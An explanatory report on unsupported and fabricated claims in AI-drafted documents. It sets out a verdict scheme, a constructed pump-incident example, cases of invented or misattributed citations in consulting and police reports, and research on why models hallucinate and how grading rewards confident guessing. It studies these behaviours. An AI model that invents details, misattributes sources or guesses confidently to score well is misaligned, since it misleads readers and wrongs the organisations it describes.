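# Unsupported factual claims in AI-drafted reports and how to trace claims to evidence

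## What an unsupported claim is

An unsupported claim is a factual statement in an AI-drafted document that the source evidence neither establishes nor contradicts. It may be true, and it can read as smoothly as the sentences around it. Language models now draft many evidence-based documents that people used to write, including incident reports, audit findings, clinical notes and literature reviews, and most readers will never go back to the evidence. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified Misguidance* that people who use language models with web search treat citations as a sign of grounding and rarely check the cited pages.

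A claim here is one factual statement that a checker can test by itself, and a sentence may contain several. The evidence record is the fixed, numbered set of documents, logs, notes and data that the report being checked may rely on. A checker compares each claim with this record and gives one of four verdicts. A claim is **supported** if all of it follows from an identified item in the record, and **contradicted** if it conflicts with the record. It is **unsupported** if the record neither establishes nor contradicts it. It is **overstated** if it has some support but is stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence.

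### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. A pump at a water company stops overnight, and the company asks a language model for a one-sentence account. The record has four items:

- E1, an alarm log showing that pump 2 stopped at 02:14
- E2, an operator's note: "restarted pump 2 about 03:00"
- E3, a register showing the last service on 11 January
- E4, a list of 37 calls about low pressure between 02:30 and 04:00

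The model writes, "Pump 2 failed at 02:14 because of a worn bearing, cutting supply to about 1,200 homes until an engineer restarted it at 03:00." This 23-word sentence contains eight claims on a fairly strict count.

| Claim in the draft | What the record holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 2 stopped at 02:14 | E1 shows exactly this | Supported |
| The stop was a failure of the pump | E1 shows a stop and no reason for it; a power cut or a deliberate shutdown would also stop the pump | Overstated |
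| A worn bearing was the cause | Nothing; E3 gives only a service date | Unsupported |
| The stop cut off the supply to homes | E4 shows calls about low pressure, starting 16 minutes later | Overstated |
| About 1,200 homes lost supply | Nothing; E4 counts 37 calls | Unsupported |
| The restart came at 03:00 | E2 has "about 03:00" | Overstated |
| An engineer did the restart | E2 is an operator's note and names nobody | Unsupported |
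| Supply returned with the restart | Nothing on when pressure recovered; calls run to 04:00 | Unsupported |

Only the first claim can stand as written. The bearing and the 1,200 homes are fabrications, details the drafter produced without evidence. They are probably the two details a manager would act on.

Some of these verdicts are arguable. An operator who writes "restarted pump 2" most naturally means "I restarted it", so "an engineer" is probably wrong. But an operator can also be an engineer, so "unsupported" is the safer verdict. The late calls are hard to reconcile with the supply coming back at 03:00, though someone who rang at 03:50 may have been complaining about the supply at 02:50. Nothing in the draft flatly contradicts the record. A draft that put the stop at 01:40 would, because E1 gives the time as 02:14.

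Overstatement needs its own verdict because part of the claim is worth keeping. E2 does support a restart at about 03:00, and the draft only dropped the word "about". *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for scoring exaggeration in scientific papers, defines overclaiming as wording or framing that amplifies a claim beyond what the paper's own evidence supports. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) breaks a claim down further, into Claim(h, s, b, m), where h is the hypothesis, s its strength, b the boundary within which it applies, and m its modal status (such as possible, supported or demonstrated). A drafter can leave h unchanged and overstate any of the other three. "Cutting supply" overstates the strength, because it turns low pressure into no water. It also overstates the modal status, because the record shows only that one event followed another, while the draft presents the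 first as the established cause of the second. "The whole district lost pressure", based on reports from 37 callers, would extend the boundary too far.

Models have often overgeneralised when summarising scientific text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their originals. Three of the ten models tested, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, generalised more broadly than the original in 26 to 73% of cases, even when prompted for accuracy. The age of these models alone is no reason to dismiss the result, because the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the earlier ones.

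A verdict depends on both the claim and the record it is checked against. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had two language models label 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, with a human settling disagreements. Each claim was labelled twice, once with the discussion between authors and reviewers as evidence and once with only the manuscript. The scale was much like the one above (supported, partially supported, not supported, not determined). The number of claims labelled "not determined" was 84 with the discussion as evidence and 359 with only the manuscript. The scale was clear enough to use, since two human annotators who independently labelled 300 of the claims agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

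Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in a different way in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They gave models single paragraphs from published papers and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. In about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra withdrew at least one of the authors' claims. Two PhD students compared its rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the withdrawals corrected real overstatements, although the evidence for this was in parts of the papers the model had not seen.

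### Truth, support and citation

People checking a draft often treat three questions as one: whether a claim is true, whether the record supports it, and whether its citation points to the right place.

A claim can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. Suppose a fitter opens pump 2 a week later and finds a worn bearing. The draft was right about the cause, but the claim was still unsupported when it went out because nobody could have learned it from E1 to E4. Or suppose the alarm system's clock ran six minutes slow. Then "pump 2 stopped at 02:14" is false, even though E1 supports it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case where the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the source.

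If the bearing really was worn, why should anyone mind that the record lacked it? Because on that morning nobody knew. A manager who ordered new bearings for every pump would have been acting on a guess without knowing that it was one. The contractor who serviced the pump on 11 January, and whom the draft more or less blames, is in a worse position. There is no inspection to question, no photograph, no name of anyone who looked. A supported claim gives an opponent something to attack, even if it is only a slow clock. Against the bearing, all the contractor can do is deny it. (Once the fitter's report joins the record, the claim becomes supported, and the contractor can argue with the fitter.)

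A citation can be wrong even when the claim is right. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, describes a model that put a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. This is misattribution, a real finding attached to the wrong source, and it seems to be far more common in this field than invented references. Of the 4,863 citations Jeong audited, 0.7% did not lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, according to one model acting as judge, or 10.6% according to a judge from a different model family.

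A citation to the wrong passage needs a different repair from a missing fact. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a checker on that basis in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. When a cited passage does not support its claim, the checker searches for another passage that does, tests the replacement, and then changes the citation without changing the claim. It flags any citation it cannot repair.

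A text's citations can be mostly accurate while many of its statements still lack full support. Human raters in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that 89.5% of Bing Chat's citations supported the statements they accompanied, but that citations fully supported only 58.7% of its statements.

A cited document can support a claim even if the model did not use it to produce the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense, because the model appeared to answer from what it had learned in training and then match a document to the answer. This matters to someone investigating how the model works, but not to someone who only wants to check the claim, since the document supports it either way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces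 to Trust*, distinguish between support and use for the same reason, and point out that a false item in an AI agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

### What "hallucination" covers

Most of these faults are commonly called "hallucinations", a term whose meaning has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then adopted it, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, introduced the lasting distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there. Later writers narrowed "intrinsic" to outright contradiction, so the two terms correspond fairly well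 to "contradicted" and "unsupported".

In this older usage, a hallucination can be true. One summary in the study correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they make for a better summary that is factual given background knowledge. That seems reasonable for a news summary, but it is a poor standard for a report that somebody may have to contest. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. The models of 2020 were far weaker than today's, so that percentage is not a good guide to current drafts, but a reader who has only the source still can't tell which additions are true.

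As models began to answer questions without a source text, "hallucination" gradually came to mean falsehood. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses it for plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Liu and colleagues try to cover every usage with one definition, in which a hallucination is a claim in the output that is false relative to a stated reference, which may be the real world or a single document. They distinguish "unknown" claims from "false" ones and count only the false ones as hallucinations. This suits their purposes, but if E1 to E4 are the reference, the worn bearing is "unknown", so the worst detail in the pump draft is not a hallucination.

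In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how this confusion affects automated checking. A faithfulness rule flags an answer if it contains any claim that the reference does not sufficiently support. A factual-correctness rule flags an answer only if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if a claim is specific and untrue. If an answer adds a true claim that the reference does not support, only the faithfulness rule flags it.

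Human annotators labeled 900 short answers for factual correctness, and language models then judged the same answers under each rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed the largest gap between the rules. On 300 answers from one small model, it flagged 144 that the human annotator had passed when it used the faithfulness rule. It caught every answer the annotator had flagged, but their overall agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.021). Under the factual-correctness rule, false alarms fell to 40, misses rose to 17, and kappa rose to 0.619.

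Valjakka and colleagues count the 144 flags as errors because they were testing whether claims were true. For a report tied to a record, many of those flags could be what an editor wants, and the researchers acknowledge that faithfulness is often the right target in evidence-grounded work. A figure for "hallucinations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

### Attributable to identified sources

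Traceability is based on an earlier formal standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Under AIS, a sentence s is attributable to the passages P that the system supplied with it if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

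A sentence must make sense on its own before anyone can check it against a source. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a conversation about George Harrison in which the system answers "he was 25 years old". They test the answer's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but can be understood without the conversation. Here, the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this claim, because the reader can calculate his age from the two dates.

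AIS does not test whether a claim is true, and it leaves the quality of the source to other measures. It does require a pointer to the evidence, so a sentence with no passage, or with the wrong one, fails. Traceability extends this requirement to a whole report, so that a reader can follow each claim to the exact item of evidence it rests on. For example, "According to E1, pump 2 stopped at 02:14" is traceable. "According to E3, a worn bearing stopped pump 2" is not, because neither E3 nor any other item in the record supports it.

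Rashkin and colleagues asked their annotators to give the whole output a single yes or no. The answer had to be no if the wording misled, important context was missing, or even slight details had changed. The pump sentence would get a no. The four verdicts are just as strict, but they also let an editor see that "03:00" needs one word restored and that the claim about the bearing has no support.

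The test's weak point is its generic hearer, because real people differ in what they know. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a news story describes Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket in 1963 and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A reader who knows that the winner gets a green jacket would agree that he won "according to the story", but other readers might not. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that they follow from the document only with outside knowledge. Averaged across models, about 9% of the model-written summary sentences they annotated were in this class.

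When the record is fixed, a claim that relies on an outside fact stays unsupported unless that fact is added to the record as a numbered item. If everyone at the water company knows that pump 2 feeds a district of about 1,200 homes, the district map belongs in the record, and a draft can then state that fact. "Cutting supply to about 1,200 homes" would still be overstated, because the map doesn't show which homes lost water that night.

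## Unsupported claims in published reports

In June 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG took down a report about organisations that use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Several of the organisations in it had told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's account of them was wrong. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and doubtful citations, had found the errors. The report had been out for more than seven months when KPMG took it down, according to the dates in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public register of AI failures.

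### The KPMG report

KPMG wrote that the Swiss bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance, on a platform developed with Microsoft. A UBS spokesperson called this "factually incorrect", according to *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a *Financial Times* story carried by Swissinfo. Swiss Federal Railways said a passage about its journey-planning agents was "not accurate". Transport for London said it was "misleading" to state that it used agents to predict and manage congestion. KPMG also wrote that NHS Greater Manchester, part of England's health service, used agents to predict readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. A spokesperson there said this "doesn't really align" with the press release behind the claim, which announced an AI tool to help diagnose lung cancer.

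These replies differ in strength. UBS and the railway contradict KPMG. The word "misleading" in the reply about London could mean that the claim is only overstated. The Manchester reply is about the source. The press release does not support the claim, but some hospital in the area could still have such an agent.

All 45 footnotes in the report belong to case studies like these, and GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* assesses each one. Five accurately cite a real source. Another 28 resemble a real source but have a wrong title, author or date. The remaining 12 are too vague to match to any source. One consists of the name of a Czech online shop, the phrase "AI-enhanced Retail Logistics" and a year.

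How many of the 45 references failed depends on the criterion used. GPTZero labels 40 of the titles fake but only 16 of the references hallucinated. Three of the five references described as accurate have a wrong author or year, according to GPTZero's own notes. None of the 45 has been proven to cite a source that does not exist.

GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify support the text they accompany. Twelve do, seven do in part and 14 do not. Combining the two sets of verdicts gives this:

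| Condition of the reference | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, and GPTZero is unsure what to call it (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Altered, and GPTZero calls it hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The condition of a reference turns out to be a poor guide to the claim. Someone who checked only whether the references were real would have passed the UBS footnote, because *FinTech Magazine* did publish an article on how the bank uses Microsoft's AI platform. The article does not describe agents. The same checker would have thrown out six claims that their sources do support. The numbers are small, and some verdicts are debatable. (GPTZero gave a passage on Mercedes-Benz only "partial support" on the ground that a human would hardly have picked so poor a source, which is a different fault.)

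The altered titles also do some harm, because many readers skim the notes only to see whether the sources look relevant, and the made-up wording makes these sources look relevant. A 2019 press release about a Japanese railway company, "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", doesn't mention AI, but KPMG's notes list it as "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications". The word "AI" was also added to the titles of pages about the energy company Enel X and the insurer Sun Life Philippines, though GPTZero found no mention of agentic AI on either page.

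KPMG said it takes accuracy seriously and had removed the report while it investigated how the report came to be published. It also said it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include human checks of content and sources. By then trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

One figure that spread this way was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG credited it to "KPMG research". The obvious candidate is its annual survey of chief executives, but that survey has 71% for 2025 and 64% for 2024. The 55% may well come from another survey, but nobody outside the firm can tell because the note does not identify one. Taking down the report does not correct the articles that repeat the number.

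### Invented sources

Drafters seldom make up a reference from nothing. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation of his own work that he did not recognise. It had three errors, each of which might look like a slip on its own. The title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, the journal was given as *Nature*, and the DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, did not lead to the preprint.

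The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health service staffing plan that contained references of this kind. Some of them credited real researchers with papers they had not written, Fortune (2025) reported. Deloitte said that it stood by its recommendations and that it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations. It later submitted an amended version, according to AB magazine. As of November 2025, no refund had been publicly reported, though Deloitte's Australian firm had just repaid part of its fee for a different report.

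Deloitte's defence could be correct. If a recommendation has plenty of other evidence, losing one paper doesn't weaken it. But if that paper was the only evidence, the recommendation now has none, and the province can't tell from a corrected reference list which recommendations are unsupported.

In 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy because its reference list contained works that do not exist. He thought the most likely explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

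Individual cases like these don't show how common the problem is. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues measured the frequency of fabricated references in biomedicine in *The Lancet* (2026). They audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, an open archive, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They used software to compare some 97 million references with bibliographic databases and counted a reference as fabricated if it matched no known publication. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Raconteur gives the rate for early 2026 as 56.9 per 10,000 papers, a twelvefold rise since 2023.

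That rate counts references, and a paper can contain several, so the share of papers affected in early 2026 was lower, at about one in 277. Of all the references in the audit, roughly one in 24,000 was fabricated. All three figures describe the same problem, but a writer can make it seem more or less alarming by choosing which one to report.

The affected papers averaged between one and two fabricated references each. In the report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026, by contrast, hallucinations affected up to 60% of the references, according to AB magazine. A reader who checks five references in a report like EY's will probably find a bad one. But a spot check will usually miss one false reference among forty sound ones, so a reader who wants to catch it has to look up all of them.

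### Real sources that do not support the claim

The next instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four references in them meet GPTZero's definition of a citation that AI made up. One is a study of air quality in Riyadh that GPTZero could not find in the journal named. More often, the source exists but has little to do with the sentence that cites it. Jeong's audit of biomedical answers found the same pattern.

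Some of these mismatches are obvious on opening the source. PwC cited a page on American packaging laws for a passage about batteries, and a German-language statement by an association of bus companies for a graphic of "global megatrends". Others take some reading to find. PwC put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook, which gives 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects that the drafter misread a chart, because the agency's 2026 data give 13 million as the number of electric cars sold. If so, this is a misattribution, and a search for "13 million" on the agency's site could appear to confirm the claim about charging points.

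KPMG's report contains two other kinds of unsupported claim. Its case study of Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, describes the company as using AI agents to manage smart appliances and car charging in people's homes. The matching press release announces that Verbund's investment arm has invested in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up whose software manages energy for commercial and industrial customers. The drafter seems to have attributed the start-up's product to its investor and changed the customers from businesses to households. In the case of KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, the agents mentioned in the source are people, not AI.

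Dates can quickly show that a source does not support a claim. The JR East press release is from 2019, years before AI agents were on sale. PwC cited an article about the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, as evidence that the clinic used a platform made by the chip company Nvidia. The article does not mention the platform, and Mayo and Nvidia announced their collaboration in January 2025, three months after PwC's report came out. They may have worked together before the announcement, but a report from October 2024 needs a source from that month or earlier.

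People who write about such errors can make them too. In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consulting firm Accenture. The headline of Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) places all 31 in one Accenture report, but the article's summary places them in three papers and describes two of those as not official Accenture publications. The article therefore doesn't support its headline, which is the part most people will see.

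### Invented facts about real organisations

Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* reporting on Accenture, lists false citations, misattributed studies, and case studies that do not appear to exist. Invented facts like those in the case studies can do more damage than a bad footnote because they make claims about particular people or organizations. They may also have no footnote to check. In a passage outside the footnoted case studies, KPMG described "Sara" as a mobile chatbot that could change Emirates passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant that the airline introduced in 2023, and it cannot change bookings.

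West Midlands Police in England made the most serious error of this kind. In October 2025 the force advised the group that oversees safety at Birmingham's football grounds about a coming match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the group barred Maccabi's supporters. The police report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first told a parliamentary committee that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The police advice also had other grounds, so the supporters might still have been barred without the error. But checking either club's fixture list would have exposed it before the group met.

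A claim is harder to disprove when there is no record, such as a fixture list, to check it against. One of the PwC reports, *Transforming Governance*, promotes a framework called "Citizen Pulse", which is supposed to analyse what people think of public services as they use them. PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. The footnotes for Denmark and Australia lead to the front pages of government websites, and those for Saudi Arabia lead to the site of a national development plan. For the United States, PwC cited a 2022 press release from the software company Qualtrics, which mentions neither Citizen Pulse nor the two agencies PwC named as users.

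GPTZero claims in its headline that PwC hallucinated a product and its government customers. The evidence is good but doesn't fully establish that. GPTZero found little public sign of the framework outside this one report, but it also found that PwC Australia ran surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, so something by that name did exist in one of the four countries. No public evidence supports PwC's claim for the other three. None of the four governments has denied the claim, whereas UBS denied KPMG's, and PwC could settle the matter by naming a contract.

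PwC said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", in a statement quoted by eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). That would be enough to fix a true claim with a bad footnote. But if no Danish agency uses Citizen Pulse, no citation can support the claim that one does, and PwC would have to remove it.

### Which errors come to light

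GPTZero finds these reports with an automated search for suspicious citations. This method can show what the errors look like, but not how common they are among consulting reports, because nobody has counted the reports that passed. GPTZero also picked the four reports in its PwC investigation for their citations, which weakens a finding it stresses there, that hallucinated citations, high scores on its AI detector and fabricated claims go together. To test the link, it would need to check the claims in a random sample, including reports whose references look fine.

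Invented references dominate the public cases partly because they are the easiest error to find. A program can look up millions of titles overnight. The biomedical audit set out to do only that, so it did not count real papers that fail to support the sentences citing them. Finding those requires someone to read the papers. Neither check would catch the claim about a worn bearing in the pump report, because that draft has no references and its evidence is inside the company. Incident reports, audit findings and clinical notes are mostly like the pump report, and few outsiders see them, let alone the evidence behind them.

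It is not always certain that AI was involved. Deloitte and West Midlands Police said it was. KPMG's statement does not make clear whether it was, and the AI Incident Database's *UBS* entry lists the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. Accenture attributed the errors in one of the three papers, a report on agriculture, to human error and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. That may be right, although Guildford's first explanation also left AI out.

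Investigators therefore rely on signs that vary in strength. One link in a PwC report carries a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The tag is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find the page, but weak evidence about who wrote the sentence. Consistently paraphrased titles, as in KPMG's notes, are a fairly good sign, because people who copy titles rarely reword them forty times. Paul Esau of GPTZero also pointed to a fact that PwC cited three times in two pages from three different sources, and said that no human would do that, though three people working on one draft might. GPTZero calls these references "vibe citations", a term for citations that probably came from generative AI, so counting them requires a judgement about their cause.

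The cause of an unsupported claim matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a report than it does to the press. A claim that a tired analyst made up is as unsupported as one from a language model. The cause matters more to the firm, which has to know what went wrong to prevent it from happening again.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in its investigations, which end by inviting readers to try its product. It says the product catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but acknowledges a higher rate of false alarms because the tool flags any citation it cannot verify online. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that critics fault AI detectors in general for false positives. GPTZero's statement that *Transforming Governance*, excluding its end matter, is 100% likely to be AI-generated comes from the company's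 own detector and deserves little weight without other evidence.

The findings about particular claims are better supported. GPTZero published its verdict on each reference, so readers can check them, for example by searching the JR East press release for the word "AI". The *Financial Times* asked the organisations concerned about KPMG's claims and relied on their answers. Unlike GPTZero, those organisations had no software to sell.

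## Why language models add details the evidence does not contain

Researchers can explain fairly well why a language model gets a fact wrong when it answers from memory. They know less about why a model that is given four items of evidence adds a detail found in none of them, such as a worn bearing. Several mechanisms probably contribute, and the two with the most developed theory come from research on answers from memory.

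### Training to predict text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Birthdays are a good test because no rule connects a person to a date. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a result about such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It applies to a base model, which has learned to predict text in the first stage of training (pretraining) and has had no further training. A good predictor is calibrated, which means roughly that the probability it gives to a kind of statement matches how often that kind appears in real text.

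Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once as the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text will be absent from the training text, so a calibrated model must assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. The model has no information to separate the true ones from the false ones. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. The exact bound subtracts a little for miscalibration, for the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, and for the size of the sample.

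Kalai and colleagues extended this result by linking writing to marking. Divide all the plausible statements on a subject into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. An item passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of items the model marks wrongly, and g is the share of errors in what it writes, then

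g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the miscalibration at that threshold, which ordinary pretraining keeps small.

To prove this, suppose the model wrongly passes a fraction a of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction b of the valid items. The model gives each error it passes a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them at least a fraction a of the time. If it is calibrated, it also gives about b of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and errors account for the rest. The total error rate is therefore at least a + b − |V|/|E|, less any miscalibration, and a + b equals 2m because each kind of item makes up half the test.

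For a birthday the model has no information about, the bound is almost exact. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates assigns each 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer could be worked out from the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and counts correctly.

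The theory gives a lower bound on errors only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. The theory also does not explain the invented references in the consulting reports. Kalai and Vempala point out that a publication usually appears many times in the training text, on CVs and in indexes, so inventing references is not statistically necessary. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

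"Hallucination" also has a special meaning in this theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution the training documents came from. If that distribution is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. This is close to what "unsupported" means in this report, except that the evidence record is the whole distribution.

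The floor no longer applies when the user supplies the evidence. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate in that case, because someone could compare each output with the source and discard the unsupported ones. The marking bound supports the same conclusion, since m can be close to zero when E1 to E4 are in the prompt and careful reading is enough to tell valid claims from invalid ones. Yet models do add facts that the supplied documents don't contain, as Kalai and Vempala also note, even when the instructions forbid it.

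Training models to predict text may still contribute to unsupported details. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones. Similarly, an engineer who wrote "because of a worn bearing" in an incident report had seen the bearing, and nothing earlier in the report implied that cause. A model trained on thousands of such reports learns to state a cause at that point, without access to the inspections that justified the original statements.

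### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant and to reduce errors like these. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests make these errors harder to reduce. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

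Suppose a model has a 40% chance of guessing right, and a right answer earns one point. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess earns 0.4 points on average, while not answering earns zero. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess averages 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so the model scores higher by not answering. The table gives the average value of a guess for other cases.

| Chance of being right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
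|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers lose no points, guessing raises a model's expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. For guessing to help only when confidence is above t, a wrong answer must lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues give 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit their own formula. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt penalties of this kind for wrong answers and to state the threshold in the question. They doubt that extra hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

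This account assumes that a model has some information about how likely it is to be right. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that support this assumption, in which researchers could identify hallucinations from a model's internal weights, its probabilities or its answers to further questions.

It is harder to say how much of the problem comes from grading. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". It identifies the best strategy for a test-taker under a given scoring rule but does not measure how far any particular model has adopted it. One recent result at least shows the trade-off between answering more questions and making more errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos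 5 on factual questions answered from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 would therefore score higher on a test that ignored wrong answers, although its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error.

The examples in this work are mostly short questions with one answer, but the incentive to guess also exists in drafting. Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove it, because a guess still scores higher than no answer when the search finds nothing. If a reviewer marks incident reports for completeness, with one point for the cause and one for the number of customers affected, the pump draft gets both points. A draft that said the cause was unknown would probably lose a point, unless the reviewer knew the record well enough to see that it didn't establish the cause.

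### Training on human preferences

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which answer is better. If raters prefer full, specific and confident answers and don't check each detail, an invented detail can raise an answer's rating. This could happen whether or not the model has documents to work from.

There is good evidence for parts of this explanation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding models for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training in its experiments. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. Both studies used models that are now old, but the raters were people, so the findings about how they judge answers are presumably less dated.

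Rubrics can also favour longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its health benchmark, HealthBench, can reward length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, which can reverse a ranking. Before adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, ahead of the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After adjustment, Sol was ahead, with 57.0 to GPT-5.5's 56.5.

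An answer may be long because it contains more true information. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which preference training made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A rater can recognise a conspiracy theory without looking anything up, but would have to read E4 to see that "about 1,200 homes" is invented. Preference training may therefore be better at removing errors that raters can recognise immediately than errors they can find only by checking the evidence. Nobody seems to have measured that difference directly.

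In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein makes the point more generally, saying that developers optimise for speed, satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Klein's opinion is informed, as he is a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, but he also has a commercial interest because the company sells an AI product.

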